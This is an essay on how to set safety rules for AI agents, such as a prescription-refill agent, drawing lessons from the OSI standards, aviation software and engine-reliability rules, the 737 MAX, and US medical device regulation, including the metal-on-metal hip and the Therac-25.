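Companies can game outcome rules too. An agent that passes the hardest 40% of requests to a pharmacist will make fewer errors, so the rule has to count referrals as well. An outcome rule also works only if somebody can observe the outcome in time. A clinic can count wrong doses, but nobody can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion before deployment. Regulators therefore still need rules about design and process for the rarest and worst failures.

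### Why OSI lost to TCP/IP

In the 1970s, computers from different makers often couldn't exchange data. In 1977 the International Organization for Standardization set up a committee to design Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a comprehensive set of networking standards. Almost every government preferred OSI to TCP/IP, the internet's protocols, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015). In 1988 the US Department of Commerce told federal agencies to buy only OSI-compliant computers after August 1990. Yet by the mid-1990s the world had settled on TCP/IP, which researchers with US military funding had developed for their own network.

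In the IEEE Spectrum article *OSI*, the historian Andrew Russell attributes OSI's failure mainly to how the committee worked. Any interested party could join, and IBM's delegates skilfully steered the discussion to suit their company. Computer and telephone engineers could not agree on a basic method of sending data, so they included both, which made OSI larger and more complex. Companies also had to buy the standards on paper, whereas TCP/IP was free. In 1989, an OSI supporter received a standing ovation for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?"

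Two engineers who took part in these events responded to the article on a mailing list. Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, puts more weight on TCP/IP's head start, because a network is more useful when more people are on it. Crocker (2013), in *OSI*, disputes Russell's account of 1992, when internet engineers rebelled against leaders who wanted to adopt an OSI protocol. Russell attributes the revolt to prejudice against OSI, whereas Crocker thinks the protocol had a reasonable chance but the leaders chose it before the engineers had finished comparing the candidates.

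US agencies helped TCP/IP win by paying researchers to build it into popular operating systems and, on 1 January 1983, forcing the military network's users to switch. This mandate came after engineers had working code, and it covered a network small enough to change. Early adoption still had a drawback, because the designers had not foreseen how many addresses a worldwide network would need. Engineers defined a replacement in 1996, but 17 years later it carried only about 1% of internet traffic.

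OSI's history is therefore a good argument against specifying a complete system before anyone has run much of it. Like Paul David's work on technical standards, it is less relevant to setting a limit on failures.

### Who can afford to comply

Some compliance costs are the same for small and large companies. Suppose a regulator requires 3,000 checked refills without an error for each new version of an agent, and a company releases six versions a year. At three minutes a check and $100 an hour, the checks cost $90,000 a year. A company that handles a million refills a year pays 9 cents for each. A start-up that handles 10,000 could not comply, because it would need to check 18,000.

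Dickinson adds that large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. The Orange Book restricted competition even though its evaluations were free. When the Air Force asked for a B2 operating system, a procurement officer rejected the requirement because only one product, Multics, could meet it in time.

Standards can also help smaller companies. OSI's founders wanted common rules partly so that others could compete with IBM. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, acknowledge that compliance costs can shut out small companies. They propose modular standards with numbered versions, so that a company could write one machine-readable description of its system and reuse it across countries. Start-ups could also share test cases, or a public body could pay for testing. Exempting small companies from the limit itself would be harder to justify, since a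 wrong dose is just as dangerous when a start-up's agent chooses it.

### What delay costs

A rule that keeps a helpful product off the market harms the people the product would have helped. Critics make this argument against medical device rules and against waiting for near-perfect self-driving cars while human drivers kill people. The size of the harm depends on what people use in the meantime and on whether the rule improves the product.

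Suppose clinics make 20 serious errors per 100,000 refills, and a new agent would make 10. A rule delays the agent's release for a year while its developer reduces the rate to 5. At a million refills a year, the delay leads to 100 additional serious errors. Once released, the improved agent makes 50 fewer a year than the original would have, offsetting the additional errors after two years. But if the developer would have made the same improvement after release anyway, the delay had no benefit. And if the original agent would actually have made 40 errors per 100,000, the delay prevented 200 serious errors that year.

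The comparison should also include patients who can't get a refill at all without the agent. Often nobody has good figures for either the agent or the clinics, which is another reason to start measuring early.

### Rules that expire

Dickinson and Frazier cite California's flammability rule for furniture as an example of a mistake that spread. From 1975 the state required the foam in furniture to resist a small flame. Manufacturers met the requirement with chemical flame retardants, some of them potentially toxic, and the rule effectively became a national standard. California did not replace the test until 2013. The new test checks whether furniture smoulders, and manufacturers can usually pass it without the chemicals.

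If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier recommend three safeguards. A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. A sunrise clause delays a rule until certain conditions are met, such as the regulator having the expertise to enforce it. A review clause specifies in advance who will judge whether the rule worked, and by what measure. They doubt that legislators will use these tools well, because voters reward visible action more than patient revision. Leicht sees a similar problem with laws that wait for a trigger, because politicians get little credit for a law that does nothing yet.

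Expiry dates also have drawbacks. If a limit on refill errors will lapse in three years, a developer may stall rather than redesign its agent, and a deadlocked legislature could let the protection end without deciding to. A law could reduce this risk by letting the numerical limit expire but keeping the duty to record failures, because reviewers will need those records to set the next limit. Opponents of a rule can also abuse a sunrise clause by refusing to fund the regulator, which postpones the rule indefinitely.

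### Whether to demand evidence first

Many opponents of early rules say that policy should follow evidence. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, for instance, published an essay called "Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) answer in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that this demand can be self-defeating. If a regulator won't make hospitals report AI agents' errors until someone shows that the errors are common, the reports needed to show this may never be collected.

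Casper and his co-authors want the first AI rules to produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such rules, including independent risk assessments and incident reporting. They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence to delay regulation. This shows that companies can abuse calls for evidence, though many people make them in good faith.

Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan and 18 colleagues defend evidence-based policy in "Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025). Like Casper and colleagues, they want policy to generate evidence, for example through testing before release, more disclosure by companies and legal protection for outside researchers. The two groups differ mostly on how to treat serious risks for which there is still little evidence. Casper and colleagues worry that a high standard of proof will lead governments to neglect those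 risks, while Bommasani's group puts more emphasis on grounding policy in credible evidence.

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that while such disagreements last, governments should build resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They oppose drastic measures that make sense only under one contested forecast. A clinic could keep enough pharmacists to take over if it had to switch its agent off, and share reports of failures with other clinics. These precautions would help whatever the agent's failure rate turned out to be.

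However, resilience may need early requirements too. A clinic under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to lay off its spare pharmacists long before it needs them. Resilience, like staged release, is also a poor defence against a single failure that kills thousands.

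## Aviation and industrial software, where requirements follow the consequences of failure

When an airliner loses its controls, resilience can do little for the passengers, so aviation regulators try to make such failures extremely rare from the start. Decades ago they settled on a scale that sets a permitted failure rate for each degree of harm. Engineers place a new system on that scale only when they design it, so the graded requirement already covers systems nobody has thought of yet.

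The US version of the scale is in guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

| Class of failure | Worst effect | Permitted average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as a dead seat-back screen | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
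| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Designers classify a system by doing a functional hazard assessment, in which they consider what would happen to the aircraft if each function stopped, gave wrong results or acted when it shouldn't. The FAA expects them to do this assessment early and update it as the design develops.

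### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out a safety target for Concorde and the aircraft that followed it. In the 1960s they estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. All the systems on a new aircraft together should therefore cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million hours.

Nobody could tell whether an aircraft met that total until engineers had analysed every system. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total of one in 10 million equally among them, giving each a limit of one in a billion. The European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, says that the figure of 100 was chosen "arbitrarily".

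Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, reaches the same number another way. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million flight hours. If each aircraft has 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight hour, the fleet would have about one such accident on average in its lifetime. But some modern aircraft types have fleets of thousands, and 5,000 aircraft with the same flight hours and failure rates would have about 50 accidents.

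Regulators have kept the number anyway. The FAA justifies this by citing acceptable safety in service. It also warns that the number is not an accident-rate goal, and that a favourable calculation doesn't count if experience shows that the failure can happen. Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. This rule has probably done as much for safety as the number, since designers must provide backups even when their probability estimates are wrong.

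So a rough number, set early, has lasted half a century. But the regulators started from a known accident rate for existing aircraft, and anyone setting a number for AI agents would often lack such a baseline.

### What DO-178 asks of software

Most manufacturers follow a standard called DO-178 for aircraft software. The first version, from 1982, described good practice in general terms. The 1985 revision introduced three software levels, and the 1992 revision, DO-178B, was a complete rewrite with five, according to Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (2012). A committee began work on DO-178C in March 2005 and finished in November 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) describes DO-178C as an update to version B that adds supplements for newer programming methods.

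The level depends on the worst thing that a fault in the software could do to the aircraft. A higher level brings more objectives, such as reviewing the requirements or tracing each one to the code that carries it out:

| Level | Worst result of a fault | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 71 | Each condition in a decision, shown to matter by itself |
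| B | Hazardous | 65 | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 57 | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 28 | 26 | The main requirements only |
| E | No effect | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program raises the wing spoilers only if the wheels are on the ground and the engines are idling. One test with both conditions true runs every statement, which is enough for level C. Level B needs a second test in which the spoilers stay down. Level A needs a third, so that each condition has been the only false one in some test. At the higher levels, people outside the development team must also do more of the checking.

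None of these objectives is a failure rate, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) points out that DO-178C itself says reaching a level does not give the software one. Testing can't establish rates as low as one in a billion. A slide in Rushby's *Scientific Certification* sums up the regulators' approach: "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried". Software fails whenever it meets conditions that its designers got wrong, rather than by wearing out as a pump does. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a fault and then fail on 29 February 2020.

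This leaves a gap in the logic, since it isn't obvious why more reviews and tests should make a failure rarer by any particular factor. Rushby's 2011 paper offers a way to connect them:

P(software fails) ≤ P(it has a flaw) × P(it fails, if it has a flaw)

Nuclear regulators assume that the software has a flaw and test it heavily to limit the chance that it will fail. Aviation regulators in effect assume that flawed software will fail, so they rely on making a flaw unlikely in the first place. Rushby doubted that DO-178B could reduce the chance of a flaw to one in a billion. Judging from incidents in service, he thought recent aircraft software might fail once in every 10 million hours, or more often. If the extensive testing of whole aircraft already limits the chance that flawed software will fail to one in 1,000, level A could achieve that rate by leaving about a one in 10,000 chance of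 a flaw, which is still impressive but far from the official target.

### Safety integrity levels in industry

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in settings such as chemical plants, does attach numbers to its levels. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A system that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown valve, gets a limit on failures per demand. One that works continuously gets a limit per hour. An annex on software that already exists also lists how long a failure-free record would have to be, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce:

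| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free demands needed (95% confidence) | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 300 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 3,000 | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30,000 | 300 million |
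| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 300,000 | 3 billion |

These are the rule-of-three figures for the strict end of each range. A plant could plausibly collect 300 demands but not 3 billion hours, so for the higher levels IEC 61508 also has to rely on how engineers develop the software.

The required safety integrity level (SIL) depends on what else protects people. Suppose a tank would burst once in ten years without protection, and the plant's owner will accept one burst in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which is SIL 3. If the owner adds a relief valve that independently prevents nine bursts in ten, the shutdown system may fail on one demand in 200, which is SIL 2. A simple guard around an AI agent could similarly lower the reliability that the agent itself needs, provided that the two don't fail together.

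### Whether the standards deserve the credit

When Rushby wrote in 2011, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error. Software had also saved many lives by warning pilots who were about to fly into the ground. This record is some evidence that DO-178 works, but not proof.

Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, call that argument unconvincing. Both work for NASA, and in 2014 they organised a workshop on how to test whether such standards work as hoped. Careful companies might build safe software and also comply with the standard, without compliance being what makes the software safe. Several people at the workshop thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. Nobody has properly measured even the correlation between compliance and safety, partly because inspectors differ in how strictly they apply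 the same text.

Rushby lists other possible causes. Investigators study every accident and incident, few companies build aircraft systems, most of them have done so for a long time, and a new generation of aircraft arrives only every 10 or 20 years. AI developers share few of these advantages. Adopting DO-178's objectives for AI might therefore copy the part of aviation's approach that mattered least, though no one has good evidence for that either. A standard could also help indirectly, for example by keeping incompetent companies out or giving an inspector grounds to refuse a bad design.

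### Twin-engine flights as a record-based requirement

Aircraft engines are easier to judge by their record. The FAA long kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport because it considered them less safe than those with three or four engines. According to the FAA (2003), a new generation of very reliable twin-engine airliners undermined that premise in the 1980s.

Under rules usually called ETOPS, the FAA in 1985 let airlines apply to fly twin-engine airliners up to 120 minutes from an airport, which opened the North Atlantic to these planes, according to *ETOPS Redefined* (Chiles, 2007). A 180-minute limit followed in 1988. The FAA's *AC 120-42B* (2008) also lists special 15% extensions of these limits, to 138 minutes in 1994 and 207 minutes in 2000. New rules in 2007 allowed still longer diversions, and by 2011 some Boeing 777s had approval for 330 minutes.

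Each step required a lower rate of in-flight engine shutdowns. The FAA's *Appendix K* sets the limit across the world fleet at 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for 120 minutes, 0.02 for 180 minutes (a figure Defense Daily also reports), and 0.01 beyond that.

A rough calculation shows how these limits affect the risk of losing both engines. Suppose both engines only just meet the limit, they fail independently, and the first always stops at the farthest permitted point:

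| Diversion time | Chance per hour that either engine stops | Chance that the other stops before landing | Chance per flight hour of losing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 420 million |
| 240 minutes | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 1.25 billion |

The permitted distance doubled between the first row and the last, while the estimated risk fell by more than a factor of ten.

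This worked because regulators could count single-engine shutdowns long before an aircraft lost both engines. The FAA normally wanted 250,000 engine-hours of service before it approved 120 minutes, and a year of reliable operation at 120 minutes before it approved 180. An engine at the 0.05 limit would shut down about 12 times in 250,000 hours, which is enough to estimate a rate. In nearly every case, the aircraft would land safely on the other engine. For a refill agent, the similar warning event is a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches. A regulator could tie each extension of the agent's authority to the rate of caught errors, as long as pharmacists still check carefully after a thousand correct refills.

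Engines can also fail for a shared reason, in which case multiplying their individual failure probabilities understates the risk of losing both. In 2018 the FAA cut the limit for some Boeing 787s to 140 minutes because compressor blades in their engines could crack. If one engine stopped, the other would have to run at high thrust for hours, making a crack more likely. A requirement based on an operating record should allow regulators to tighten limits like this when the evidence changes.

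The FAA did not always require a service record. In May 1994 it set special conditions under which the Boeing 777 could qualify, as soon as it was certified, to fly routes up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport, with more demanding tests and analysis replacing the usual years of service. European regulators objected and held their airlines to 120 minutes for the first year, according to Air & Space's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful*. The FAA could accept tests instead of a record partly because engineers already knew how earlier twin-engine jets and their engines failed.

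### The Boeing 737 MAX

The scale was sound in the case of the 737 MAX, but one system ended up at the wrong level. The aircraft's large engines tended to push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose back down. In the first design, MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when the aircraft was both at a steep angle to the airflow and under high g-forces.

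Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic trim software, in normal flight as "major", according to a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board. That class permits one failure in 100,000 hours and doesn't rule out dependence on a single sensor. A "catastrophic" classification would have required a failure rate 10,000 times lower and no single point of failure. Boeing chose the milder class on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. It tested this in a simulator by moving the tail, but did not simulate a broken sensor, which could cause that movement and would also have shaken the control column and set off several other warnings.

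In 2016, flight tests showed that the aircraft needed similar help at low speed. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition, so one faulty angle sensor could activate MCAS. The software could also act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing judged the hazard no worse than before and kept the classification. The FAA didn't require a new assessment because, a spokesman later said, the change had not affected the most critical phase of flight. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings repeatedly activated MCAS.

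The rules already required Boeing to reconsider a hazard when a design changed, so the failure was in how people applied them. An international panel of regulators found in 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made the effect of the changes hard to see. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result, and it also had a reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS, because it had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

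The FAA also delegates much of its checking to manufacturers' employees. In 2011, Rushby reported two arguments for this practice, that insiders know the system better and that regulators lack the staff. After the crashes, Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, and the FAA's 2024 guidance does so.

The same thing could easily happen to an AI agent. A prescription-refill agent might start with permission to renew a fixed dose, and an update that looks small to its developer might later let it adjust the dose. A rule requiring the agent to be reclassified whenever its authority grows would help, especially if someone other than the developer decides whether it has grown.

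### What transfers to general-purpose AI

Bloomfield and Rushby divide safety engineering for critical systems into eight steps and find that a general-purpose model causes trouble in most of them. The first five run from describing the system's surroundings to checking that the safety requirements address every hazard. These steps depend on knowing how the system will be used, which the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know. Nobody understands a large trained model well enough to do the next two, which are specifying how the system works and verifying that it works that way. The last step, the overall safety case, depends on all the others.

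Aviation has a partial answer to the first difficulty. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself. A health regulator could likewise classify the use instead of the model, so that the same model counts as minor when it drafts appointment reminders and hazardous when it changes the dose of a blood thinner. The regulator could also copy the Concorde derivation. Suppose one refill in 100,000 now ends in serious harm, and the regulator allows the agent a tenth of that rate. If pharmacists can list 20 ways in which the agent could cause such harm, splitting the allowance equally gives each a limit of one in 20 million refills.

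This division does not work for an agent that can run any command on a hospital's computers, because nobody could complete the list. A fixed rate per use has the same weakness as aviation's fixed rate per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when a system repeats them on a vast scale. A popular model may handle more cases in a day than a clinic does in a decade.

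The second difficulty, which aviation regulators are now working on, is that DO-178 asks engineers to trace each requirement to particular lines of code, but a trained network has no line that corresponds to "recognise a runway". In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), acknowledges that such behaviour may be difficult to describe fully through requirements. It asks for other evidence about where the training data came from, how well they represent real conditions, how the system copes with disturbances, and how its operator will notice if performance declines. All of this applies within a declared operational domain, the conditions for which the developer says the system is suitable.

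EASA also grades AI by how much people rely on it. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 it acts under a person's oversight, and at level 3 it acts with little or no human involvement in real time. EASA's first regulatory proposal, in November 2025, prepares for levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The proposal encourages "controlled experimentation" where the risk is lower, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026 it also published draft guidance that it says is the first in the series to explore level 3.

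The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety also favours a gradual approach, starting with low-risk uses. It separates AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service.

EASA insists that AI can't lower the level of safety expected in aviation, so the existing limits stay in place while regulators look for new kinds of evidence. This is demanding because Bloomfield and Rushby judge that the tests available for learned components give very low confidence. EASA relaxes its demands when people fully and independently check an AI tool's output, and the tool may then not need formal approval. But it warns that having a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself, which is what the MCAS classification relied on.

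The pace at which aviation writes its standards may be the hardest part of its approach to transfer to AI. DO-178C took six years and eight months to write. A committee on AI agents that worked at the same speed and finished in December 2026 would have started before OpenAI released GPT-3. The classes of harm and the duty to reclassify a system could stay the same for decades, as they have in aviation, but the list of acceptable tests would need revision far more often.

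## Medical devices, where the rules came after the products

Aviation regulators usually assess a new system before it carries passengers, but in the United States, companies could for decades sell most medical devices without showing anybody that they worked. When Congress began to require evidence in 1976, hospitals were already using thousands of products that no regulator had assessed. Congress sorted devices by risk, much as aviation regulators sort failures, but it let the old products stay on the market. Most new devices since then have only had to match an older one.

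### From limited powers to three classes

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 banned companies from shipping adulterated or misbranded devices between states, according to the FDA's chronology. The agency could act against a bad device, but usually only after it had gone on sale. After Congress tightened the drug laws in 1962, the FDA was able to demand evidence for a few devices by treating them as drugs, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011).

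In September 1970, a government committee led by Ted Cooper, head of the national heart institute, proposed dividing devices into three classes, regulated to different degrees (Institute of Medicine, *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, 2010). A few months later, the company A. H. Robins began selling the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb. It caused severe infections, and thousands of injuries were reported, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

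Accounts differ on how much the Dalkon Shield influenced the law. Tarver (2026), in *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments*, credits it with spurring Congress, while the trade magazine MD+DI points out that the law's drafters had nearly finished when the controversy broke. A workable plan existed before the Dalkon Shield went on sale, but Congress did not pass it until May 1976.

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 set up these classes:

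| Class | Example | What Congress intended |
|---|---|---|
| I | Toothbrush | General rules that apply after sale |
| II | Infusion pump | A performance standard for that type of device |
| III | Metal-on-metal hip implant | FDA approval of each device before sale, based on evidence that it is safe and effective |

A device that sustains life, prevents serious impairment or carries an unreasonable risk falls into class III if too little is known to write a standard that would make it safe. In 1976, Congress required each manufacturer of such a device to prove its own product safe until somebody could write a general standard. Opponents of early AI rules often argue that nobody knows enough yet to write them, which is the same difficulty Congress faced.

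The plan for class II failed because the FDA lacked the staff to write the performance standards. In 1990 Congress made the standards optional and let the agency impose "special controls" instead, such as particular tests or follow-up studies.

### How old devices became the yardstick

The amended law also covered new devices that resembled old ones. Under section 510(k), a manufacturer notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling a device. If the FDA finds the device "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate, the manufacturer can sell it on the same terms. A device without a predicate goes into class III automatically.

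The Institute of Medicine describes 510(k) as a temporary measure to help the FDA while it classified the devices already on sale, but it became the main route to market. Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, says that 98% of devices that need review before sale go through it, and defends it as the right approach for most of them. A slightly altered infusion pump does not obviously need the same trials as the first artificial heart.

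The weakness is that when the FDA classified the devices sold before 1976, it considered the risks of each type but did not assess whether individual products were safe or effective. It then let companies match a new device to an earlier one, which could itself have been matched to another, and so on back to a product from before 1976. Between 1976 and 2009 the FDA turned down only 1–4% of notifications a year for lack of equivalence, according to the Institute of Medicine. Refusing more would have meant more full reviews, and the FDA had too few people to do them.

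A chain of comparisons can also hide a gradual decline. If each comparison is too coarse to detect a failure rate 10% higher than the predicate's, after ten steps the rate could be 2.6 times the original, although every device looked equivalent to the one before. The same could happen to an AI model if its developer tested each update only against the previous version.

### The metal-on-metal hip

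Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the origins of the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. Its ancestry went back more than five decades and included 95 devices.

The ASR XL's chain of predicates went back to three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976. Surgeons had long since stopped using all three because patients needed repeat operations far more often than with other hips, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). The hips still counted as predicates, because only an order from the FDA or a court disqualifies one. If a manufacturer voluntarily withdraws a bad product, others can still cite it. The ASR XL also combined features that had each appeared in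 some earlier device but never together.

The clearance record that Innolitics reproduces shows how small each step could look. DePuy's 2008 application described a "line extension" that added larger cups and heads to a system the FDA had cleared in 2005. The Australian joint registry had already reported high revision rates for the ASR family, first doing so in 2007, according to *Framing the failure of medical implants*.

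In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR XL patients had needed a repeat operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements generally. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

A trial might have caught this. At the reported rates, 300 patients followed for five years would have needed about 39 repeat operations, compared with fewer than ten if they had received an ordinary hip. But five years is a long wait for each new design. The Australian registry recorded so many operations that a difference was detectable after nine months of follow-up. Good records after sale would have limited the harm much sooner than the American system did, though they could not have protected the first patients.

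Laboratory tests were not conclusive either. FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* reports that failed implants had worn down more than the tests submitted before clearance predicted. The agency has since helped develop tests with harsher loads.

### What the Institute of Medicine advised and what changed

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government on health, to review the system. Its committee concluded in 2011 that 510(k) could not become a test of safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was equivalence to any earlier device. It recommended replacing the process rather than spending more on repairing it.

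The Institute of Medicine committee did not think unsafe devices had caused a public health crisis, but part of its complaint was that nobody had good enough data to tell. For the same reason, it could not determine whether 510(k) helped or hindered innovation. After 35 years and tens of thousands of clearances, a regulator that had collected better records could have answered both questions.

California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process* reported that the FDA and the industry's main trade group rejected the central recommendation. 510(k) stayed in place, but Congress made two useful changes in 2012. It simplified the procedure for requiring full approval of the old class III devices, and it opened a more direct path, called De Novo, for new devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. Under De Novo, the FDA reviews the first device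 of a type on its merits and sets special controls that later devices of that type must meet.

Metal-on-metal hip implants show how slowly the 1976 law took full effect. They belonged in class III from the start, but manufacturers could use 510(k) until the FDA formally called for full applications. An expert panel advised in 2001 that the implants should stay in class III. In January 2013 the FDA proposed requiring full applications, and its *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016) gave manufacturers until 18 May 2016 to file them, 40 years after the law was passed. No metal-on-metal total hip implant now has FDA approval.

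Even full approval does not always involve a randomized trial, as Rita Redberg, one of the researchers who traced the hip's ancestry, points out in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013).

### The Therac-25 and the missing rules for software

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had brought it to the US market as the equivalent of earlier machines. But the older Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical locks to stop a dangerous beam, while AECL left much of that work to software on the Therac-25.

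Leveson and Turner (1993) report in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that one programmer wrote the software over several years, partly from older code, with very little documentation. In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing had dealt with programming errors and left any that remained out of the calculation. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

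AECL's quality manager told users that the software had 2,700 hours of testing, but later said he meant 2,700 hours of use. By the rule of three, even 2,700 hours without a failure would only have shown that the machine failed less often than about once every 900 hours. One of the faults appeared only when an operator corrected a prescription very quickly, so it could easily go untriggered in ordinary use.

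The fault that killed patients on the Therac-25 was also in the Therac-20, but nobody was hurt there because the Therac-20's hardware blocked the beam. This is probably the best evidence for the "guard" that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for components nobody fully understands.

In February 1986 AECL told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no similar incidents, although two other clinics had already reported suspected overdoses. After the sixth accident, 20 months after the first overdose, the FDA asked that clinics stop routine treatment. It also insisted on a hardware lock in addition to corrected software. Leveson and Turner describe an FDA official who doubted that anyone could find all the ways the software might fail and so wanted protection that did not depend on finding them.

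The FDA afterwards added software to its procedures, and from 1990 Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices. The international standard for medical software, IEC 62304, followed in 2006. It divides software into three classes, depending on whether a failure could cause no injury, minor injury, or serious injury or death. The higher classes require more detailed design and testing. In every class, developers must control changes and investigate reported problems, and for most software they must also keep track of code written by others.

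IEC 62304 sets no maximum failure rate. Its first edition told manufacturers assessing hazards to assume that the software would fail, which ruled out the kind of calculation AECL had made. The standard's requirements therefore cover the process and the protection around the software, as DO-178's do in aviation.

Leveson and Turner warned that strict standards can hold back progress and lead companies to feel that their only responsibility is to comply. Leveson returned to the case three decades later in *The Therac-25* and still found many engineers too confident in software.

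### What strictness costs

Economists have measured how much regulation delays new types of medical devices, while the debate about AI relies mostly on guesswork about such delays. In "Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty" (2017), Ariel Dora Stern compared FDA approval times for the first high-risk device of a new type with those for later devices of that type. Approval took 7.2 months (34%) longer for the first device, which implies about 28 months rather than 21. Stern estimated that this delay cost at least 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to make these first devices.

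The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was, and it shrank when the FDA published objective guidelines on what it wanted to see. Some of that improvement may have come from the FDA's growing experience, since an agency can write guidelines only after learning something about a product. Still, the finding suggests that early requirements are not purely a burden on innovators, because much of the pioneers' delay came from not knowing what the FDA required.

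In "Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality" (2020), Matthew Grennan and Robert Town compared American and European rules for coronary stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, using hospital data from 2004 to 2013. To sell a stent in the United States, a company had to run trials showing that it was effective. European rules required less evidence, so European doctors had more stents to choose from and got many of them earlier. But they also had less information, and their use of a new stent fluctuated more while they learned how good it was.

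Grennan and Town used these patterns to estimate a model of the market. In the model, the United States required close to the amount of testing that maximized total benefit, Europe would have gained from requiring more, and learning from ordinary use was a poor substitute for trials. This is one estimate for one type of device, and a stent is easier to test in a trial than an AI agent that gets a new model every two months.

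In a working paper, "Regulating the Innovators", Parker Rogers compared device types that the FDA moved to a lower class, with looser requirements, to similar types that it didn't move. After a move from class III to class II, patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by about 200% relative to the comparison group. Rogers found no measurable increase in serious injuries and deaths from defective devices, and for some types the rate fell.

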